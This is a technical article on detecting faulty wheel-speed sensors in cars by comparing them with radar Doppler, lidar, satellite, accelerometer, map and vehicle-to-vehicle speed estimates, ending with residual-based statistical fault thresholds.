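A fixed object to one side approaches more slowly than the car drives. If the object is $x$ metres ahead and $d$ metres to the side, its distance is $R = \sqrt{x^2+d^2}$. When the car drives straight at speed $v$, $x$ shrinks by $v$ metres every second and $d$ stays the same, so

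$$u = -\frac{dR}{dt} = v\,\frac{x}{R} = v\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of travel and the line to the object. The distances cancel out, and only the angle remains. A mistake in that angle matters little for objects ahead and a great deal for objects at the side:

| Angle | Approach speed at 25 m/s | Approach speed at 20 m/s | Error in a calculated speed of 25 m/s if the angle is 1° wrong |
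|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s | under 0.01 m/s |
| 20° | 23.5 m/s | 18.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 60° | 12.5 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 80° | 4.3 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

Suppose the example car's radar measures a road sign at 20°, approaching at 23.5 m/s. Software that takes the car's speed from the faulty wheel sensors predicts 18.8 m/s, so the sign seems to be moving towards the car at 4.7 m/s. Radar programs commonly use such a difference to find other road users. For example, the program in *Image Frame Dynamic Object Segmentation and Ego Motion Estimation* (2026) predicts the approach speed of each echo and treats echoes that differ substantially from the prediction as possible moving objects.

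One object could really be moving like that, but every wall, post and parked car ahead would show a similar discrepancy, largest straight ahead and shrinking with the cosine of the angle. The simplest explanation for that pattern is an error in the car's estimate of its own speed. To check the wheels this way, the software must use the measured approach speeds before any other program has corrected them with the wheel-derived speed.

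### Speed and turn rate from a single scan

*Instantaneous ego-motion estimation using Doppler radar* (Kellner, Barjenbruch and colleagues, 2013) turned this pattern into a method that needs only one radar scan. Much current work builds on it, and Texas Instruments (2021) adopted it in a reference design to separate moving objects from fixed ones.

1. Collect the echoes of one scan. Each has an angle $\alpha$ and an approach speed $u$. The software does not have to find the same object in an earlier scan.
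2. Pick a few echoes at random and assume that they come from fixed objects. If the radar moves forwards at $v_x$ and sideways at $v_y$, each echo should satisfy $u = v_x\cos\alpha + v_y\sin\alpha$. Two echoes are enough to solve for the two unknowns.
3. Count how many of the other echoes lie close to the resulting curve.
4. Repeat with new random picks, and keep the curve that the most echoes support.
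5. Discard the echoes that lie far from it, which come from moving objects or are false. Fit the curve again to all the remaining echoes by least squares.
6. Convert the radar's motion into the car's speed and turn rate.

Steps 2 to 4 use RANSAC (random sample consensus), a technique for fitting a curve to data that contain many wrong points. The event-camera test at 32 m/s used the same technique to reject bad image points. An ordinary least-squares fit to all the echoes would be much less reliable. Suppose ten echoes come from straight ahead, seven from fixed objects approaching at 25 m/s and three from a lorry approaching at 3 m/s. A least-squares fit gives their average, 18.4 m/s, while RANSAC finds the seven that agree and gives 25 m/s.

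The car's turn rate can be calculated from the radar's sideways motion. In a bend, the middle of the rear axle moves only forwards, while a radar at the front of the car also moves sideways, towards the inside of the bend. If the radar faces forwards and sits on the car's centre line, a distance $\ell$ ahead of the rear axle, the turn rate is its sideways speed $v_y$ divided by $\ell$. For example, at 25 m/s on a bend of 250 m radius, a radar 3.5 m ahead of the axle moves sideways at 0.35 m/s, so the turn rate is 0.1 radians per second. This method assumes that the rear wheels do not slide sideways. In a skid, it would count some of the slide as turning. A 2014 extension, *Instantaneous ego-motion estimation using multiple Doppler radars*, removes the assumption by combining measurements from at least two radars, which also gives the car's sideways speed.

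### How many moving objects the fit tolerates

There is no single limit on the share of moving echoes, because the answer depends on how many random picks the software makes and on whether the moving objects agree with one another. Zhu, Yarovoy and Fioranelli (2023), in *DeepEgo*, searched for the best settings for Kellner's method on five recorded drives. They settled on five echoes per pick, 60% of echoes assumed good, and a 99% chance of at least one pick without a bad echo. The standard formula for the number of picks is

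$$k = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-w^s)}$$

where $p$ is the required chance of success, $w$ the share of good echoes and $s$ the number of echoes per pick. Their settings give 57 picks. If only 30% of the echoes are good, those 57 picks have a 13% chance of including a clean one, and the software would need about 1,900 to get back to 99%.

More picks help only if the fixed objects form the largest group of echoes consistent with a single speed. Suppose a scan has 40 echoes from fixed objects and 60 from vehicles moving at several different speeds, with no more than 20 at any one speed. The software still calculates the car's true speed, because the fixed objects are the largest group. If all 60 come from a convoy moving at one speed, the software instead calculates the car's speed relative to the convoy. The result would be zero if the convoy kept pace with the car, or 20 m/s if the convoy were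 moving at 5 m/s, the same speed the camera gave because of the cyclist.

Moving objects usually account for a small share of radar detections. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (Zhu, Ravindran and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed objects and false echoes make up almost 97% of the detections in RadarScenes, a public collection of radar recordings from ordinary traffic. But this is an average, and some situations are harder. *Landmark-based Vehicle Self-Localization Using Automotive Polarimetric Radars* (Weishaupt, Tilly and colleagues, 2024) warns of wrong estimates in dense traffic, and Lisus's team found that RANSAC could easily lock on to moving vehicles where there was little else to detect.

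To rule out implausible speeds, Weishaupt and colleagues reject estimates that imply an impossible acceleration, and Lisus and colleagues reject any candidate more than 6 m/s from the previous radar estimate. *RAVE* (Štironja, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) accepts a new speed only if it is within 7.5 m/s of the average of the last five and implies an acceleration of no more than 10 m/s² since the last one. In one indoor test, 3 of the 789 estimates accounted for most of the error. Filtering them out cut the root-mean-square error in forward speed from 0.224 to 0.098 m/s.

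For the example car, the acceleration limit is the useful one. If a slow line of traffic shifted the estimate from 25 to 20 m/s, the new estimate would pass both the 6 m/s and the 7.5 m/s limits. But with ten scans a second, a drop of 5 m/s between scans implies a deceleration of 50 m/s², which no road car can achieve. The previous speed in this comparison must come from the radar or an accelerometer. If it came from the wheels, the filter could reject correct radar speeds because they disagreed with a faulty wheel sensor.

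Another approach is to jointly track moving vehicles and estimate the car's own motion. Wang, in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that this outperformed a RANSAC-based method in simulated traffic.

### Errors in angle, height and timing

Weishaupt's team found the fit sensitive to errors in the radar's mounting, but a small twist to the left or right affects the turn rate far more than the speed. If a forward-facing radar points 1° off and the software doesn't correct for it, the whole calculated velocity rotates by 1°. For a car driving straight at 25 m/s, the calculated forward speed drops only to 24.996 m/s, but the sideways speed rises from zero to 0.44 m/s. With the radar 3.5 m ahead of the rear axle, that sideways speed would produce a false turn rate of 7° per second. A knock to the bumper could therefore make the turn rate unusable while the speed remains usable.

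Height causes a different error, because many radars measure only the horizontal angle. If the car is moving at 25 m/s, an overhead sign 5 m above the radar and 20 m ahead approaches at only 24.3 m/s, since the line from the radar to the sign slopes upwards by 14°. Zhu and colleagues saw this error with treetops, which both their program and their reference labels marked as false echoes. RANSAC can discard a few such echoes, but a scan dominated by high objects would make the speed estimate slightly too low.

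Ghost echoes occur when a radio wave bounces off a second surface, such as a guard rail, on its way to or from an object. The radar then registers an object where there is none. RANSAC removes ghost echoes that are inconsistent with the echoes from fixed objects, so ghosts matter most when there are few real echoes.

A radar can also have a bias that grows with speed. Lisus and colleagues found one in their spinning radar, a type that scans all the way round the car, and suggested that the car's movement might be disturbing the rotation. They fitted a straight line to the bias using separate drives and subtracted it. They also had to adjust the conversion from radar signal to speed by a factor of 0.944, without which a true 25 m/s would read about 23.6 m/s. Their reference for these corrections combined satellite, inertial and wheel data, so the calibration depended partly on wheel sensors.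 Once set, the correction should stay fixed, as with the camera's height.

A delay in radar data causes speed errors when the car accelerates or brakes. In *RAGE*, Malvezzio, Musiuo and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 80–100 milliseconds between the radar scan and the arrival of its data on an autonomous racing car. During braking at 6 m/s², a speed that is 100 milliseconds old is 0.6 m/s too high. Their software avoids this error by assigning each measurement to the time of the scan. The delay still takes up much of the 150–250 milliseconds that a car typically has to react to a fault in a brake component. According to Zhu (2025), acceleration during the scan itself can also distort the measured speeds.

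### Speeds beyond the radar's range

Most car radars measure speed by comparing the phase of the echoes from successive pulses. If an object moves too far between pulses, the phase change looks the same as that of a slower object, or of one moving the other way. Engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes a wagon wheel seem to turn backwards on film. The true speed is

$$u = u_m + 2nV_N$$

where $u_m$ is the measured speed, $V_N$ the highest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity, and $n$ an unknown whole number.

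The racing car's radars have a limit of 26.5 m/s, but the car reaches 70 m/s. At 30 m/s, a wall straight ahead appears to be receding at 23 m/s. Malvezzio and colleagues choose the $n$ that brings each measurement closest to the speed they expect, which they derive from earlier radar data and an inertial unit. This works as long as the expected speed differs from the true speed by less than 26.5 m/s.

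The radars that Weishaupt and colleagues used have a limit of only 5 m/s, because they alternate between differently polarised signals and so repeat each one less often. Taking the expected speed from the wheels would be risky with these radars. If the car were doing 25 m/s and the wheel sensors gave 15, the software would interpret an echo from straight ahead as 15 m/s and seem to confirm the wrong reading.

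Weishaupt's team do not need an expected speed. They copy every echo to each speed it could represent, then use RANSAC to find the largest consistent group of copies. Wrong copies do not form a proper cosine curve. In the case above, copies that are 10 m/s too low give 15 m/s straight ahead but 2.5 m/s at 60°, where a car travelling at 15 m/s would measure 7.5 m/s. The radar therefore needs echoes from a wide range of angles, and theirs covers 60° to either side.

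### How accurate radar is on the road

Lisus and colleagues drove about 111 km in Ontario, covering four routes four times each at speeds of up to 28 m/s. Their estimates of forward speed had a root-mean-square error of 0.13 m/s in the suburbs and 0.18–0.19 m/s on a highway, through a tunnel and over a long bridge. The 5 m/s error in the running example is more than 25 times as large. Their radar turned four times a second, so they got a new speed estimate only every 250 milliseconds.

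Zhu's 2025 paper reports much smaller errors with ordinary fixed radars. Its method uses a small neural network to estimate which echoes come from stationary objects, then fits the speed by weighted least squares. On 63 drives totalling more than 70 km, the error in forward speed was 0.37–0.47 cm/s for the two front radars and 2.03 cm/s for one facing sideways. The team tested each drive with a network trained on the others, but all the drives used the same car. They also capped errors at 50 cm/s to limit the effect of mistakes in the reference data. An error of 5 m/s therefore counts the same as one of 0.5 m/s, although how well a cross-check works depends on how often such large errors happen.

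The earlier *DeepEgo* network, tested on 79 km of the same collection, had about half the average speed error of Kellner's method. The improvement was clearest at high speed and in fast corners. Kellner's method was the best of the older methods compared and processed 215 scans a second on one processor, so it remains a reasonable choice for a simple check.

The evidence is more limited at racing speeds. Malvezzio and colleagues found that their estimates agreed closely with an optical speed sensor over a lap at up to 70 m/s, but they call these results "more anecdotal in nature" because no public recordings allow a comparison with other methods.

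Radar also measures speeds too low for passive wheel sensors to detect. Štironja's program treats the car as stationary when the typical approach speed is below 0.05 m/s, whereas a passive wheel sensor may already read zero at 0.8 m/s (3 km/h).

### Matching lidar scans

Most lidars measure distance but not speed, so the software has to estimate speed by comparing two scans. The usual method, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each point in the new scan with the nearest point in the old one, calculates the shift and rotation that bring the pairs closest together, applies them, and pairs the points again. When the result stops changing, the total shift is the distance the car has moved between scans, which is 2.5 m at 25 m/s with ten scans a second.

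Lisus and colleagues ran this method on the same drives as their radar. The table compares the method's drift, measured the same way as the KITTI errors, with that of a simple combination of radar speed and a gyroscope.

| Route | Radar speed and gyroscope | Lidar scan matching |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 1.02% | 0.15% |
| Highway | 1.31% | 0.27% |
| Tunnel | 0.81% | 26.77% |
| Bridge | 0.69% | 20.95% |

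Lidar was far more accurate where the surroundings had distinct shapes, and it failed as soon as the car entered the tunnel. Two smooth parallel walls look the same from any point along them, so two scans fit equally well when one is slid forwards or backwards over the other. Matching them can show how far the car is from each wall but not how far it has travelled. Since the tunnel took up only about a third of each 2.5 km drive, the error inside it was probably much larger than the average. The bridge had few fixed objects, and they formed a repeating pattern.

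Matching radar scans fails in the same way, with a drift of about 32% in the tunnel. Doppler measurement avoids this failure because each patch of wall has its own approach speed, even if all the patches look alike.

A failed match can still produce a plausible speed. *DeepEgo* reports that one radar-matching method drifted badly, possibly because long kerbs made the scans fit best when the software assumed no movement. If the wheel sensors had also failed and read zero, the two would have agreed. The software should therefore test whether the car's position along the road can be determined from the surroundings, and report no speed if it cannot. The lidar matching was also far too slow for real-time use, taking 415 milliseconds per scan on a laptop.

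### Doppler lidar

Some lidars measure approach speed directly. They send out a continuous laser beam of changing frequency instead of short pulses and measure the Doppler shift of the reflection, so $u = v\cos\theta$ applies as it does to radar. The shift is larger than in radar because the wavelength is much shorter. For a typical infrared laser at 1.55 micrometres, an approach speed of 23.5 m/s produces a shift of about 30 MHz.

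Earlier studies reviewed by Lisus and colleagues found that direct speed measurements from lidar kept scan matching from failing in places with few distinct shapes. Software can also use these measurements to calculate the car's speed without matching points between scans. In 2024, Weishaupt and colleagues described lidars that measure speed directly as experimental prototypes, and radar as the only mass-produced long-range sensor that did so. But Lisus and colleagues mentioned a commercial model that year, with a limited field of view.

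### Radar or camera

Radar is the better first choice for checking the wheel speed. It needs no separate source of scale, and rain and fog affect it much less than they affect a camera. It is especially valuable on snow, where the wheels and the camera can fail together. It might also detect the worn tyre that makes a true 25 m/s read 0.65 m/s too high, because that error is more than three times the one Lisus's team measured for radar on the highway. But the radar would need careful calibration. The team's correction factor of 0.944 implies that an uncorrected radar's error could be twice the tyre's.

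A camera supplies far more detail than radar. Radar returns relatively few points, with coarse angles, and may not reliably distinguish a parked lorry from one in a slow queue, while a camera image can show brake lights, lane markings and the kerb. Objects beside the car move fastest across the camera image, whereas objects ahead give the best Doppler measurement, so an obstruction on one side of the car does not necessarily affect both sensors equally.

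Traffic can make both speed estimates wrong at once. If slow lorries dominate both the image and the radar echoes, the two estimates may agree with each other but contradict wheel sensors that are working correctly.

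## Estimating speed from satellites, accelerometers and other vehicles

Slow lorries around the car can give the camera and the radar the same wrong speed. A satellite receiver measures the car's motion relative to satellites, so the lorries' motion does not affect the speed it calculates, although they may block some of its signals. Systems such as GPS and Europe's Galileo transmit at precisely known frequencies, so the receiver can calculate its approach speed to each satellite from the Doppler shift, as radar does. The signal travels only one way, so the Doppler formula does not need the factor of two used for radar. At the main GPS frequency, where the wavelength is 19 cm, an approach speed of 5 m/s shifts the signal by about 26 Hz.

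The satellite's own motion, at nearly 4 km/s, has a much larger effect, but the receiver can calculate it from the orbit data that the satellite broadcasts. Borio and Gioia (2016), in *Galileo*, write the rate at which the measured distance to a satellite changes as

$$\dot\rho = (\mathbf{v}_s - \mathbf{v}_r)\cdot\mathbf{e} + c\,\dot{\delta t}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_r$ are the velocities of satellite and receiver, $\mathbf{e}$ is the direction from receiver to satellite, $c$ is the speed of light and $\dot{\delta t}$ is the rate at which the receiver's clock gains or loses time. If the clock runs wrong by one part in a hundred million, every distance seems to change by an extra 3 m/s. Because this error is the same for all satellites, the software can solve for it together with the three components of the car's velocity. That makes four unknowns, so it needs at least four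 satellites.

A receiver could also calculate speed from the change in position between readings. According to Suzuki (2023), in *Time-Relative RTK-GNSS*, Doppler speed is usually accurate to centimetres per second, and speed from differenced positions is about ten times less accurate. If the position error changes by 0.2 m between two readings, the calculated speed is wrong by 0.2 m/s when the readings are a second apart and by 2 m/s when they are a tenth of a second apart.

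Comparing the phase of the radio wave at successive moments is even more precise. *Time-Differenced Carrier Phase Technique for Precise Velocity Estimation on an Android Smartphone* (Angrisano, Cappello and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a stationary phone under open sky for 22 minutes. The speed was typically accurate to a few millimetres per second, with no error above 6 cm/s. But the receiver must track each satellite without interruption between measurements, which is difficult on a road with bridges and tall buildings.

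### Accuracy in the open and between buildings

The US government commits to broadcasting a GPS signal with a range-rate error of at most 0.006 m/s, 95% of the time. Its public guide, *GPS Accuracy*, explains that this covers only the broadcast signal, not the receiver or its surroundings. For a complete vehicle receiver, u-blox's data sheet *NEO-M9V-20B* (2023) gives a velocity error of at most 0.08 m/s in 68% of readings at 30 m/s. The 5 m/s error in the running example is about 60 times larger than that, and the worn tyre's 0.65 m/s error is about eight times larger.

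In cities, buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between receiving a direct signal mixed with reflections and receiving only a reflection because a building hides the satellite. Both can distort the measurements, and no universal correction exists because the error depends on the receiver's immediate surroundings.

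The effect on speed depends on which way the reflecting wall faces. A wall parallel to the road reverses only the sideways part of the signal's direction, so a car driving straight measures almost the correct Doppler shift. A wall across the end of the street causes a much larger error because it reverses the forward part. For example, if a satellite is directly behind the car and 45° above the horizon, a car driving at 25 m/s moves away from it at 17.7 m/s. If the receiver picks up only a reflection from a building ahead, the car seems to approach the satellite at 17.7 m/s, an error of 35 m/s in that measurement.

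Niimi, Fujino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Position Estimation by Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filter without Integer Ambiguity Resolution*, drove a car around Nagoya Station and calculated its velocity once a second. With the plain Doppler method, 79.6% of the results were within 0.1 m/s of the reference. Rejecting suspected reflections and using estimated changes in position raised this to 83.3%. The plain method gave no speed at two underpasses, where no signals arrived. The improved method still gave one there, but for cross-checking that value is a prediction rather than a new measurement.

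Two satellites can be enough to estimate a car's speed if it also has an inertial unit. In *A Study on a Low-Cost IMU/Doppler Integrated Velocity Estimation Method*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtract one satellite's Doppler equation from the other's to cancel the clock error. The inertial unit supplies the direction of travel, leaving speed as the only unknown. On three urban drives, the root-mean-square error was about 0.3 m/s, but they kept only measurements with strong signals and favourable geometry, which meant discarding more than half the data on the worst drive. The method also assumes that the car moves in the direction it points, so a skid can cause errors in this estimate and the wheel sensors' readings at the same time.

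### The receiver's own consistency test

Ground controllers can take a few hours to identify and report a faulty satellite, according to Borio and Gioia, and they cannot detect signal reflections on a particular street. Receivers can therefore run their own test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which engineers first developed for aircraft.

The test needs more satellites than calculating velocity does. Four measurements always fit some combination of velocity and clock error exactly, even if one is wrong. A fifth can reveal a contradiction, and a sixth makes it possible to exclude the faulty satellite, as *Land mobile satellite channel model for autonomous GPS positioning estimation* (2019) explains. Angrisano's team used the following version of the test.

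1. Calculate the velocity from all the satellites.
2. Calculate what each satellite's measurement should have been at that velocity, and subtract this from the actual measurement. The differences are the residuals.
3. Square the residuals, give more weight to the more reliable signals, and add them up. In matrix form, $D = \mathbf{r}^T W \mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ holds the residuals and $W$ the weights.
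4. Compare $D$ with a threshold. If the errors are normal and the weights are right, $D$ follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns.
5. If $D$ is too large, repeat the test on smaller groups of satellites and use the largest group that passes, choosing the one with the smallest $D$ if several do.

Angrisano and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of rejecting a fault-free set of measurements. With eight satellites and four unknowns, $D$ would average 4 for such a set, and the threshold would be about 18.5.

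Borio and Gioia applied a similar test to Doppler velocity, using an antenna in a car park between three high buildings. With GPS alone, the test cut the worst horizontal error from 1.69 to 0.25 m/s. But the velocity could be classed as reliable only 45% of the time, or 62% with Galileo added. The antenna was also stationary, so it could not produce the 35 m/s error described above. Errors may be larger in a moving car, although larger errors are easier to detect.

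Traditional versions of the test assume one bad signal at a time. According to *Urban Road Safety Prediction* (2022), several are likely to occur at once on city streets. Reflections from the same building might also be consistent with each other. Software can also check whether each satellite's Doppler measurements change plausibly over time. In the road tests of *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025), this worked in open streets, but frequent signal interruptions between very tall buildings disabled the check.

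Satellite signals can also be deliberately faked, which is called spoofing. If the false signals all agree, they will pass the receiver's consistency test. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that compare satellite data with the car's own motion sensors, but also cites research in which carefully designed attacks could still succeed. A disagreement between satellite speed and wheel speed therefore does not prove that the wheel speed is wrong.

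### Adding up acceleration

Many receivers fill gaps in the satellite signal with other sensors. The u-blox module has a built-in inertial unit and can also use pulses from a wheel sensor. Over 3 km without satellites, its typical position error is 10% of the distance travelled with the inertial unit alone and 2% with the wheel pulses added. But a combined speed that uses the wheel pulses cannot serve as an independent check on the wheel sensor, so the check should use the module's satellite-only output.

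An accelerometer can provide a speed without wheels or satellites. The software starts from a known speed $v_0$ and adds up the measured acceleration:

$$v(t) = v_0 + \int_0^t a\,dt'$$

Any constant error in the acceleration accumulates too. A bias of 0.05 m/s² adds 0.5 m/s of speed error in 10 seconds and 3 m/s in a minute. Road gradients have a larger effect, because an accelerometer can't distinguish acceleration from the pull of gravity along the car's length. On a 3% uphill gradient, an uncorrected accelerometer reads about 0.29 m/s² too high. After 17 seconds, the calculated speed would be 5 m/s too high.

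Better accelerometers do not solve this problem, because the software also has to know which way the car is tilted. The inexpensive unit used by Wang and colleagues has a specified bias of only 13 mGal (0.00013 m/s²), which would add less than 0.01 m/s of error in a minute. But during simulated satellite outages of about 200 seconds, the estimate of the car's forward tilt was typically wrong by 0.54–0.75°. This produces a false acceleration of 0.09–0.13 m/s², hundreds of times the specified bias.

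Over a second or two, these errors are too small to hide a sudden fault. If the wheel-derived speed drops from 25 to 20 m/s in a tenth of a second while the accelerometer reads close to zero, the two measurements are inconsistent. A frozen reading is also easy to detect once the car accelerates.

Slow drift is harder to detect. If the wheel reading falls by 0.05 m/s every second, the accelerometer's own bias could explain the difference, and an error that grows over weeks is practically impossible to detect this way. A constant 20% error is easier to detect than slow drift but can still be ambiguous. When the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the wheels indicate 1.6 m/s², but an unnoticed 4% gradient would cause the same mismatch. If the software takes $v_0$ from a faulty wheel reading of 20 m/s, the speed estimated from the accelerometer will keep that error. Starting the estimate from a standstill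 avoids this, provided something other than the wheels confirms that the car has stopped.

### Comparing the journey with a map

A map can reveal the slow errors that an accelerometer misses. Suppose two bridges are 1,000 m apart along the road. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers the distance in 40 seconds, but wheel sensors reading 20 m/s record only 800 m. If the software can locate the car to within 2 m at each bridge, the distance based on the map is accurate to within 0.4%. The check would then expose the worn tyre too, which would make the wheel sensors record 1,026 m. It would probably miss a 5 m/s error lasting one second, because that changes the total by only 5 m.

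The car has to recognise the bridges without relying on its wheel sensors. If the software looks for the second bridge only when those sensors have recorded about 1,000 m, it may reject the correct match at 800 m.

On a bend, the software can compare the car's turn rate with the curvature of the road. A car following a bend of radius $R$ at turn rate $\omega$ has a speed of

$$v = \omega R$$

On a bend of 250 m radius, the turn rate is 0.1 radians per second at 25 m/s and 0.08 at 20 m/s. The turn rate should come from a gyroscope, not from the difference between left and right wheel speeds, which some systems use. The car's path is the main uncertainty. Driving one lane further out adds about 3.5 m to the radius, which changes the speed estimate by 1.4%, and cutting the corner or changing lanes can have a larger effect. The method can't estimate speed on a straight road.

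Maps are more useful for vehicles on rails, which have to follow the track. *Tram Positioning with Map-Enabled GNSS Data Reconciliation* (2025) uses a filter to combine satellite measurements with a map of the track. For cars, *Urban Road Safety Prediction* suggests using maps to predict where satellite navigation will be unreliable, so that a car can avoid the area or prepare to manage without it.

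### Comparing speeds with other cars

Pirani, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Vehicle Speed Fault Diagnostics and Correction*, proposed that cars exchange their positions, speeds and accelerations by short-range radio. Cars relay what they receive, so each can learn the values of cars beyond its radio range. In a simulated line of eight cars, each in contact only with its immediate neighbours, the middle two had every car's values after four rounds of messages. The network needs at least three separate routes between any two cars to tolerate one car passing on wrong numbers.

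Car $i$ then compares itself with every other car $j$ by calculating

$$e = \kappa_1\left(\Delta u - \int \Delta a\,dt\right) + \kappa_2\left(\Delta u - \frac{d(\Delta p)}{dt}\right)$$

where $\Delta u$, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta p$ are the differences between the two cars' reported speeds, accelerations and positions (car $i$'s value minus car $j$'s), and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are positive weights chosen by the designer. The first bracket tests whether the speed difference matches the accelerations, and the second whether it matches the changing gap.

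If the error exceeds a threshold for only one other car, that car's speed is faulty. If it exceeds the threshold for almost all of them, car $i$'s own speed is faulty. Suppose the example car drives in a group at a steady 25 m/s but reports 20 m/s. The gaps do not change and no car accelerates, so with both weights at 0.5 the error is −5 m/s against every other car. This indicates that the example car's own speed is wrong.

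The formula contains less outside evidence than it seems to, because the cars do not measure one another. They calculate every difference from each car's own reports, so the equation can be rearranged as $e = s_i - s_j$, where

$$s_i = \kappa_1\left(u_i - \int a_i\,dt\right) + \kappa_2\left(u_i - \frac{dp_i}{dt}\right)$$

Each car could calculate $s_i$ without a radio, by comparing its speed with its own accelerometer and positions. Exchanging data helps by cancelling errors that all the cars share, such as a satellite error that shifts every position equally. But it also cancels shared speed errors, so if every car brakes on the same ice and reads 5 m/s too low, all the comparisons give zero. A radar measurement of the gap between two cars would add evidence that is not in their reports.

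A car that detects a fault in its own speed reading replaces it with the average of the speeds implied by the other cars, for example $u_j + d(\Delta p)/dt$. The published formula for this average seems to contain an error. It sums the values from the other cars but divides by the total number of cars, so in a group of eight, seven values of 25 m/s would give 21.9 m/s. Dividing by seven gives the correct average of 25 m/s.

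Pirani and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, where one car in a group of eight correctly identified another's faulty speed. They left road tests to later work. Their design assumed a 75 MHz band for short-range vehicle radio, but in 2020 the US regulator cut the band to 30 MHz and chose a replacement for that radio based on mobile-phone technology.

### The estimates side by side

The table compares these methods with the cameras, radar and lidar covered earlier. The camera and lidar errors are average drift converted to speed at 25 m/s, so brief errors can be larger. All the methods may share a power supply or a clock with the wheel sensors.

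| Source | Update rate | Typical error at 25 m/s | When it is lost or unreliable | What it may share with the wheel sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | about 10 per second | 0.2–0.4 m/s | glare, thick fog, bare roads, large moving vehicles | distance scale, if taken from the wheels |
| Radar (Doppler) | 4 per second in the Ontario tests | 0.1–0.2 m/s | dense traffic, few fixed objects | expected speed or calibration, if taken from the wheels |
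| Lidar (scan matching) | 10 scans per second, if processing keeps up | under 0.1 m/s | tunnels, bridges, repeating surroundings | starting guess for the match, if taken from the wheels |
| Satellites (Doppler) | 1 per second in the Nagoya tests | about 0.1 m/s in the open, 0.3 m/s in difficult streets | tunnels, underpasses, tall buildings, false signals | wheel pulses, in a combined output |
| Accelerometer | 100 per second | grows by 0.05–0.3 m/s each second | after a few seconds without a fresh starting speed | starting speed, if taken from the wheels |
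| Map distance | once per pair of landmarks | 0.1 m/s, averaged over 1 km | no recognisable landmarks | landmark search, if guided by the wheels |
| Map curvature | continuous in bends | 0.35 m/s for a one-lane error | straight roads, lane changes | turn rate, if taken from the wheels |
| Other cars | with each exchange of messages | no road measurements | too few equipped cars nearby | wheel slip on the same slippery road |

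## Deciding whether two speed readings disagree too much

A sound camera and sound wheel sensors still give slightly different speeds, so the car needs a rule for which differences to ignore. The rule applies to the residual, which is the difference between what a sensor reports and what other evidence says it should report. For the wheel sensors this is

$$r = v_w - v_e$$

where $v_w$ is the wheel-derived speed and $v_e$ the external speed estimate. In the running example, $r = 20 - 25 = -5$ m/s.

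The residual is never zero, even when every sensor is working. A wheel sensor counts whole pulses, so with the 48-tooth ring described earlier, the speed it measures over a tenth of a second changes in steps of 0.42 m/s, which causes a typical rounding error of 0.12 m/s. The camera locates features only to within a fraction of a pixel, tyres slip slightly whenever they drive or brake the car, and the two speeds may refer to slightly different moments. The car therefore needs a threshold above which it treats the residual as a sign of a fault.

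### Replacing spare sensors with calculation

Much of the theory comes from aerospace research in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the usual protection against a failed sensor was another sensor of the same type. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems through Self-Reorganization*, argued that idle spares often use hardware inefficiently, and that a system with spares still has to locate a failure in time to act on it. He proposed instead a detection filter, a calculation whose error signals indicate which part has failed. He showed that a designer can always build a filter that detects any single failure in the observable part of a linear system, though he assumed that the computer running the filter was completely reliable.

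*Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978) applied the idea to NASA's F-8, a research aircraft whose controls worked through a digital computer. With three sensors of one type, a faulty one can be identified because it disagrees with the other two, but the third sensor adds cost and has little other use. Deckert's team used two sensors and calculated the third reading from other types of instrument.

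Their software averaged the difference between the two sensors over a moving window. If the average was too large, it compared each sensor with the calculated values to find the faulty one. It also made this second comparison periodically while the sensors agreed, because heat in one part of the aircraft could push both readings the same way. Two wheel sensors on one toothed ring could also be wrong in the same way. The method identified failures in a flight simulator and failures that the team added to test-flight data.

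Engineers call this approach analytical redundancy. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided it into two stages, generating a residual and interpreting it, and argued that careful design of the first stage can make the whole system robust. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, pointed out that every detection method depends on relations between measured quantities and that models of those relations are never exact. In a speed check, the relation is simply that the two speeds should be equal, but wheel slip breaks it even when neither sensor is faulty.

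### The normalised test

Whether a residual of 1 m/s is suspicious depends on how accurate the two speeds are. Suppose the wheel-derived speed has errors with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of 0.2 m/s and the camera's speed has errors with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 0.5 m/s. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the software can calculate

$$q = \frac{r^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

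The denominator is 0.29, so the residual has a standard deviation of 0.54 m/s. If both sensors are working properly and their errors are normally distributed, $q$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 in 5% of comparisons, 6.63 in 1% and 10.83 in 0.1%. A $q$ of 10.83 corresponds to a residual of 1.77 m/s, or 3.3 standard deviations.

The fault in the running example gives $q = 86$. It stands at 9.3 standard deviations, and the first comparison catches it.

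A small error is much harder to catch. If the tyre radius stored in the software is off by 2%, the wheel-derived speed at 25 m/s is off by 0.5 m/s, or 0.93 standard deviations. Working sensors disagree by at least that much in about a third of comparisons. With the threshold at 10.83, only 0.9% of comparisons with this error would raise an alarm.

Even the 0.1% threshold is too sensitive for a car, though a lower one would catch more of these errors. At ten comparisons a second, the software runs 36,000 tests an hour, so a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per test means about 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations, or 3.0 m/s. The 5 m/s fault is still well above this threshold, but the tyre error would go undetected for 15 hours on average.

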